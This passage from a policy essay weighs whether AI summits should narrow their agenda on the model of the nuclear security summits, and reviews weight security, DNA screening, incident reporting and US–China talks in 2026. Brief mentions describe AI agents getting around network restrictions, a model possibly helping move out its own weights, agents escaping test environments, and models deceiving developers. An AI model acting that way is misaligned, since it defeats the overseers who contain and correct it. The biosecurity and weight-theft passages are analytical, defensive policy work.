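India's organisers had a reason for the breadth. The declaration states that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity", and a meeting about the dangers of a few American and Chinese models would have done little to share them. The Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit* makes a similar case for Paris, where the wider agenda led to a week of side events with thousands of people from hundreds of organisations. Many of them would have had no place at a meeting like Bletchley, which had about 100 participants according to Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*

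New Delhi recorded 600,000 participants, but that figure isn't comparable because the summit was open to the public and included a large exhibition. Alanoca and Okolo also doubt that such numbers made the summit inclusive. Civil society groups were largely absent from the main discussions on the day the heads of the big technology companies appeared. A broad agenda can therefore attract many people without giving them much influence.

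Breadth probably also helped to get signatures, including from the United States, which had not signed in Paris. And it gave leaders results to take home. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported a $200 billion boost for the host. That gives a prime minister more reason to attend than a discussion of how to test models made in California would.

The nuclear summits, however, attracted about fifty delegations with a narrow agenda, so a summit doesn't need a broad one to draw many governments. A broad agenda may even make it harder to get the most senior people to return. Velasco points out that they cannot attend every AI event and need to know what a summit offers that other events don't. In about six weeks in the summer of 2026, governments could discuss AI at the G7, the UN dialogue, two other UN forums in Geneva, an American meeting on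 supply chains and a large conference in Shanghai. The AI summits could suffer from fatigue without ever having had a narrow agenda.

### The general-purpose objection

Critics of nuclear comparisons often argue that AI has too many uses for any nuclear model to fit. Most of them are thinking of treaties or inspection agencies, so their arguments apply less directly to a summit.

Afina and Lewis (2023) wrote *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* in response to proposals for an AI agency like the IAEA. Bombs need special materials, and inspectors can expose a secret programme from tiny traces of them. AI is general-purpose software, so Afina and Lewis conclude that similar inspections would fail. Even if they are right, the nuclear summits did not depend on leaders inspecting one another. They also complain that fears of catastrophe distract from existing harms, including harms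 to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries, and that complaint matters more here. A government that agrees would want those harms on the agenda, and might regard a summit on frontier models as being about somebody else's problem.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues against modeling AI governance on the system that stops more countries from getting nuclear weapons. It describes that system as an export cartel, in which a few suppliers control materials that nobody can get elsewhere. It argues that AI has no such ingredient, because smugglers can move chips and other countries may eventually learn to make them. But the Nuclear Security Summits were not mainly a cartel, since most of the governments that removed uranium were dealing with material they already had.

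The same article points out that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. This difference is more of a problem for a summit. A leader could announce that their country had removed all its HEU, but AI development has no such end point, so leaders would first have to agree on what counts as a result.

Klyman and Piliero argue in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that nothing separates peaceful AI from harmful AI as clearly as enrichment separates reactor fuel from bomb material. A system that helps chemists find new drugs might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, so leaders can't simply get rid of the dangerous kind and keep the useful kind. Klyman and Piliero still favour narrow agreements, provided these restrict how states use a technology instead of who has it.

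Governments can make a specific promise about something with many uses. In 2015, Obama and Xi Jinping pledged not to steal intellectual property through hacking, although neither country gave up its ability to hack. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous manoeuvres by their ships but not the ships themselves. Both agreements were between two powers, so they don't show that fifty leaders could do the same.

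### Choosing one danger

A summit on a technology with many uses therefore doesn't need many themes. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and fire extinguishers. Its negotiators only had to agree on how to stop the damage to the ozone layer, not on the future of refrigeration. Velasco and colleagues attribute part of the protocol's success to this clear scope. But the chemicals were more like HEU than AI, because manufacturers could develop substitutes for them.

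At their summit in Évian in June 2026, G7 leaders agreed to make the digital space safer for minors, including through coordinated measures against AI-generated child abuse images. They could do this without agreeing on how AI would affect jobs. Their agreement was one of nine declarations at a meeting with a very broad agenda, so a specific promise doesn't always need its own summit. It does need enough time and staff at the summit to work out the details.

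The Bletchley summit narrowed its agenda by concentrating on frontier models. Velasco argues that most of the successes of the first two summits, such as the safety institutes and the companies' commitments, concerned advanced AI. That is some evidence for a narrow agenda, though the American government was also more interested in safety at the time.

AI's broad use causes more trouble when leaders discuss remedies. If a summit discussed only whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon, and governments decided to restrict the models that could, hospitals, software companies and universities might all lose a tool they rely on. Their governments would then ask who decides on the restriction and who gets an exemption, which are questions about access and sovereignty. When the United States restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, users around the world lost both of them for weeks.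 The nuclear organisers rarely faced this problem, because removing HEU seldom deprived anyone of something they couldn't replace.

### What pulled the series away

Alanoca and Okolo associate the tone of the Paris summit with Trump's first months back in office and the hostility to AI safety that came with them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the agenda had already grown in Seoul in May 2024, before he was re-elected.

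Hosts probably did more than the breadth of AI to move the summits away from their original subject. Velasco and colleagues found that each AI summit largely followed its host's national priorities. Chatham House describes the New Delhi summit as a showcase for Indian technology, held while India feared that automation would damage its outsourcing industry. Switzerland wants to use the 2027 summit to present itself as a "dynamic research and innovation hub", according to Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025). The nuclear summits changed hosts too, and South Korea widened the agenda after Fukushima. But the United States had designed that series, hosted it twice and cared about the original subject throughout, whereas no government since Britain has played that role for the AI summits.

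The guest list also grew. Bletchley had 28 countries and the European Union, while France expected more than 90 countries. If 90 leaders spoke for ten minutes each, the speeches would take 15 hours. Most of these countries have no frontier developer, so the organiser has to find subjects they can usefully discuss, and the obvious ones are skills, access and investment.

### Proposals to split the summit

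Velasco and colleagues suggested in early 2025 that the summits run on two tracks. A small group of leading AI countries would work on governing advanced AI, with the main companies taking part, perhaps only as observers. A larger group would discuss how AI could serve the public, and the host would choose its topics. Representatives of the earlier summits' organisers joined a workshop for the proposal, but governments did not adopt it. In a July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues found that hosts still set the agenda, and again recommended two tracks, along with separate technical meetings.

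Velasco and colleagues list 15 countries and the European Union as possible members of the smaller group. If each spoke for ten minutes, they would finish in under three hours. But the list includes no country from Africa or Latin America. It also leaves out Switzerland, which could not have hosted the 2027 summit under the proposal because only members would be eligible to host. Velasco and colleagues recognise that a small group is likely to be criticised as a rich countries' club.

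The list also leaves out Norway and Finland, whose leaders launched the appeal of September 2026. It dealt mainly with the safety of frontier models, a much narrower agenda than New Delhi's. Countries without frontier developers evidently don't all want a broad summit. The two-track plan would put the governments that had asked most clearly for a meeting on frontier safety in the other track, while the frontier track would include the United States and China, which had not signed the appeal. A summit can't do much about frontier models without those two, but it could invite countries like Norway as guests, an option that Velasco and colleagues discuss.

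Other governments would probably want something in return for keeping to one subject, as some did at the nuclear summits. At an AI summit, they might ask for training for their own model testers, early warning when a new model can hack their hospitals or banks, or a promise not to cut off access without notice. These would give a country some of the independence Macron wants, and they belong on a safety agenda anyway. They would not replace a $200 billion boost, so a leader who mainly wants investment would still have reason to prefer a summit like New Delhi's.

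## Parts of AI that come closest to nuclear materials

Even a summit limited to frontier safety could choose from many tasks, and some suit a leaders' meeting much better than others. The table shows how well four of them meet the six conditions.

| Condition | Protecting model weights | Preventing biological misuse | Reporting AI incidents | Limiting training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A countable object | Partly: secured sites, but not copies | Partly: DNA suppliers, but not knowledge | No: nobody can count what goes unreported | Partly: computing power used |
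| State authority | Partly: private holders in a few countries | Partly: more power over suppliers than over models | Partly: officials depend on companies for the facts | Partly: needs new laws |
| An agreed harm | Partly: some of the likely thieves work for governments | Yes | Partly: no shared definition of "serious" | No |
| No penalty for acting first | Yes | Partly: customers can go abroad | Partly: a report reveals a weakness | No |
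| A known and lasting remedy | Partly: works against criminals | Partly: screening works but has gaps | Partly: familiar procedure, unsettled rules | No |
| A narrow agenda | Yes | Partly: raises disputes over access | Yes | Partly: brings in chips and trade |

Several of these entries could reasonably be a step higher or lower. The nuclear summits also can't show how much each condition matters, so the table is better for comparing the four subjects than for predicting results.

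### Keeping thieves away from the weights

Protecting a frontier model from theft is the closest match to guarding uranium. In both cases, a few organisations hold something valuable that outsiders and dishonest employees may want to steal, and whoever protects it benefits from doing so. The RAND study that Anthropic cites sorts protection into five levels, based on the kind of thief each level should stop.

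| Security level | Thief it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Most operations by the leading state intelligence services |
| 5 | Those services' highest-priority operations |

Companies know most of what the lower levels require: fewer people with access, separate networks, checks on staff and hired hackers who test the defences. When Anthropic tightened its protections in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and most other hackers but did not promise to stop the most capable states.

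One useful measure is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model. If the weights fill 2 terabytes, a thief with a connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy them in about 27 minutes. With outgoing traffic capped at 10 megabits a second, the theft would take more than 18 days, which gives guards time to notice. Text answers to customers are tiny by comparison and can still get through, but a company with millions of customers needs many such connections and has to watch them all.

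The theft of a model's weights may be irreversible. When Georgian police seized smuggled highly enriched uranium (HEU) in 2006 and again in 2010, the smugglers no longer had it. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Meta asked websites to take the files down, but it could not remove the copies people had already downloaded. Unlike uranium, a stolen model becomes outdated, falling behind the frontier within a year or two, which limits the damage to the company's lead. But a model that can help with an attack today will still be able to help with the same attack in ten years.

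A leader could bring a pledge on this to a summit, though few countries have a frontier developer. A president might promise that every frontier developer in the country would reach level 3 by the next meeting, and report two years later that government hackers had tested them all. Other leaders could count the companies that passed, but no audit could prove that no copy of a model had got out before the security work began.

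A bigger difficulty is who the thieves would be. No government at the nuclear summits was planning to steal another's uranium for terrorists, so all of them could cooperate against theft. The most capable thieves of model weights are intelligence services, whose governments would be at the summit. Governments also disagree about whether the spread of weights is harmful, since some developers publish theirs. If an open-weight model is nearly as capable as a guarded one, securing the guarded model provides much less protection.

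Developers can also copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In "distillation", they train their own model on the answers of a better one. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, notes that three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of this on 8 September.

Still, a company can protect its weights without waiting for its rivals, although strict isolation at the highest security levels would slow its researchers. Protecting the weights is also a permanent task. OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions from the inside in 2026, so a company now has to consider that its own model might help move the weights out.

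### Biological weapons and mail-order DNA

Leaders agree more about the danger of AI helping someone make biological weapons than about any other AI danger. An international convention has banned these weapons since 1975, the Bletchley Declaration and the Paris Call both mention biological misuse, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540 covers biological weapons as well as nuclear ones. Governments that dismiss the risk of losing control of AI can still accept that a terrorist might ask a chatbot for help with a virus.

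Someone planning a biological attack would have to choose an organism, learn how to make it, obtain the ingredients, produce enough of it and spread it. AI helps mainly with the knowledge these steps require. The nearest equivalent to a guarded uranium store is the companies that make DNA to order, which can supply an important ingredient. A customer sends a genetic sequence, and the company makes the DNA and ships it. Before making the DNA, companies that screen orders compare the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. If the sequence matches, a specialist decides whether to fill the order.

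Several large suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since 2009 through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. A customer they refuse can try a supplier that doesn't screen, split an order among several companies, or buy a benchtop machine that makes DNA. Researchers at MIT tested the system with disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled them. The pieces were harmless on their own, and the researchers' backing from a legitimate laboratory probably helped. Even so, a system that misses so many disguised orders would not stop a careful attacker.

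AI also makes screening harder. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign toxins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar but the toxins might still work. Some screening software missed many of them. After updates, the tools caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Screening software evidently needs regular updates, but specialists found this flaw and largely fixed it before anyone was known to have exploited it.

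Unlike safeguards built into a model, screening works whichever model the attacker used. A government can't recall an open-weight model, but it can require every DNA supplier in the country to screen its orders. It can also deny research funding to laboratories that buy from suppliers that don't screen them. The United States took this second approach in 2024, and a presidential order in May 2025 called for revising the rules.

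A pledge to screen DNA orders would suit far more leaders than a pledge on model weights, since many countries have DNA suppliers and nearly all have laboratories that buy from them. Screening takes suppliers some time and may lose them some customers to foreign rivals, so a joint pledge by many countries would be more useful than separate national pledges.

Biology lacks anything quite like HEU, however. Anthrax bacteria live in soil, and a small sample can grow into a large one. Limits on biological AI tools would also affect hospitals and vaccine makers. Developing countries have long complained that controls meant to stop biological weapons keep useful technology from them, and they would probably repeat that complaint at a summit.

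### Telling other governments when something goes wrong

Nuclear safety offers a model for sharing news of accidents. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 until workers at a Swedish power station, more than 1,000 kilometres away, detected the radioactivity. Five months later governments adopted a convention requiring a country to notify others of an accident whose radiation might cross its borders.

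That convention has a fairly clear trigger, and a country that keeps quiet is likely to be found out. An AI agent that escapes its test environment releases no radiation for other countries to detect, as a Swedish power station did after Chernobyl. If one government reports three incidents in a year and another reports none, the second may have safer models, worse monitoring or something to hide. A leader therefore couldn't present the number of reports as a result, as one could a cleared reactor.

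A leader could still promise to set up an office, staff it day and night, and pass on certain kinds of news within a fixed time. The office would depend on what companies told it. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but has no matching requirement to warn foreign governments. ABC News reported that in September OpenAI called for secure channels through which governments and critical infrastructure operators could share information about threats.

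Whoever reports first takes a risk, because a warning detailed enough to be useful may reveal which model failed and how, and a rival could exploit the same weakness. Governments could reduce this risk by describing the danger without the method, much as a company can warn customers about a software fault before it explains how the fault works.

### Limits on training

A limit on training more capable models would address loss of control most directly, but it fits the conditions worst. A fixed compute limit would go out of date, and hardly any government could legally impose one today. Donald Trump disputes the harm, and a country that limited training on its own could fall behind.

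A limit on training also gains time without making any model safe. A reactor operator who switches fuel has finished the job, but a government that stops training at some level must still decide when to let it resume, and specialists can't yet say when safeguards are good enough.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and the meetings tested which of these subjects the two leading AI powers were ready to take up. The two leaders began with the least demanding ones. After Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May, Fudan University (2026) judged that the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic dialogue between the two governments. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* expressed less confidence about what the new channels would deliver.

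The next step came on 20 September, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng met the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, for trade talks in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in only one sentence, at the end, but China's commerce ministry later called this the two sides' first dialogue on AI, according to the state broadcaster CCTV.

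Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official accounts. The White House said the two countries had "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November. China said they had agreed to establish an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November. Both governments said they had agreed to set up a channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese account didn't use it.

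Neither account defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to CCTV, said Chinese negotiators had run short of time and left the details for November. Its *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists what remained, which is nearly all the rules such a channel needs: a common scale of risks, which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if a country failed to report.

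One event from that spring shows why the definition matters. According to Huxiu's account of a CNN story, an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship and wrongly concluded in a report that it was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were preparing to board when a senior analyst rejected the report. Huxiu suggests that this event led to the incident channel, mainly because CNN published the story two days before the New York talks, but that timing is weak evidence of a cause. A definition based on an AI system escaping control would not cover this case, because the chatbot was wrong and people believed it.

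The preparations for November were just as vague. When a reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet, a foreign ministry spokeswoman referred the reporter to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. The plan included no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

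Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the countries should strengthen communication and coordination against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The readout records an agreement to draw up an action plan for relations in general, but no new agreement on AI.

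The American claims came from interviews. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought at least minimal guardrails were a good thing. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish report based on Reuters. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presents this as an agreement to establish guardrails, which is more than Trump's words support. The same article reports that Trump said that day that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

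Bessent made a firmer claim the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. He first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions. These could differ greatly in practice, since a drone that picks one target might break the first rule but not the second. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

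| Subject | American account | Chinese readouts | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Established in September | Agreed to establish it | Whether it met in November |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish it | Agreed to establish it | Triggers, deadlines and staff |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Both leaders favoured them | Not mentioned | What they would be |
| Humans in military decisions | Agreed in Shenzhen | Only a general call for human control | Which decisions, and how to check |
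| Slower development | No commitment | No commitment | Everything |

Neither government appears to have published a record of a separate dialogue session in November. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Chinese opinion article from 24 November, still described the session as scheduled for that month. Officials may have met privately, or the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. The firmest results are therefore the two commitments that both governments put in writing in September, to hold a dialogue and to set up a channel. The rest were statements of intent or one side's account of a conversation.

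These results agree with the table in that the two countries got furthest on reporting incidents and made no progress on limiting training. They also kept the talks fairly narrow, since Greer had said that chip export controls were not on the agenda. Three days before Shenzhen, the United States tightened those controls and extended them to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Weight security meets more of the conditions than incident reporting does, yet neither government's public account mentions it. The most likely reason is that each suspects the other of stealing weights. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and an official who thinks that way won't help China protect its models or explain how America protects its own. Weight security may suit a group of friendly governments, each making its own pledge, better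 than a meeting between rivals. Trump and Xi have another chance to fill in the details at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### The danger that easy subjects leave out

The main objection is that leaders would be choosing these subjects because they are easy. The nuclear summits removed material from civilian sites but left out military stocks, which held most of the world's weapons-usable material. An AI summit could repeat the mistake on a larger scale. Even perfect security at a data centre would not stop a model inside it from deceiving its developer, and DNA screening would not stop a race to build more capable systems. Leaders might also point to a list of kept promises and tell voters that they had dealt with AI.

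Clearing the civilian sites removed a real danger even though the larger stocks remained, so the objection is weaker for nuclear materials than it first appears. Preventing an engineered epidemic would also justify a summit on its own. But if loss of control is the larger danger, as the signatories of the leaders' call in September feared it might be, preventing epidemics would leave most of the risk.

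Supporters of narrow agreements reply that such agreements build habits and institutions that governments can later use for harder problems. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want Washington and Beijing to get used to talking before an emergency. The September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

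Cold War history partly supports this reply. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and on a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later. Their leaders used the hotline during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, and they signed agreements on naval incidents and missile numbers in 1972. But the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both governments, which could explain the hotline and the test ban equally well. Both countries also kept building warheads for years.

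A communication channel between governments helps only if both sides are willing to use it. The United States and China already had a military telephone link when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, but China declined the Pentagon's request afterwards for a call between the two defence ministers. An AI channel would face the same problem in the first hours of a crisis, when each side was trying to work out whether the other was to blame.

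Governments brought pledges to the nuclear summits, but this practice never extended to military stocks and largely ended once leaders stopped meeting. The removals of nuclear material and the treaty amendment did last. On that record, a narrow AI agreement is more likely to survive if governments write it into law and give an office the job of carrying it out.

Some narrow subjects would do more than others to reduce the larger danger. A slowdown would achieve little if a thief could take the paused model and continue training it, so model weights need to be secure before any serious limit on training can work. Incident reports could give doubtful leaders evidence about loss of control that they now lack. DNA screening would neither secure weights nor provide that evidence, but it could prevent a separate catastrophe, and more countries are able to promise it.
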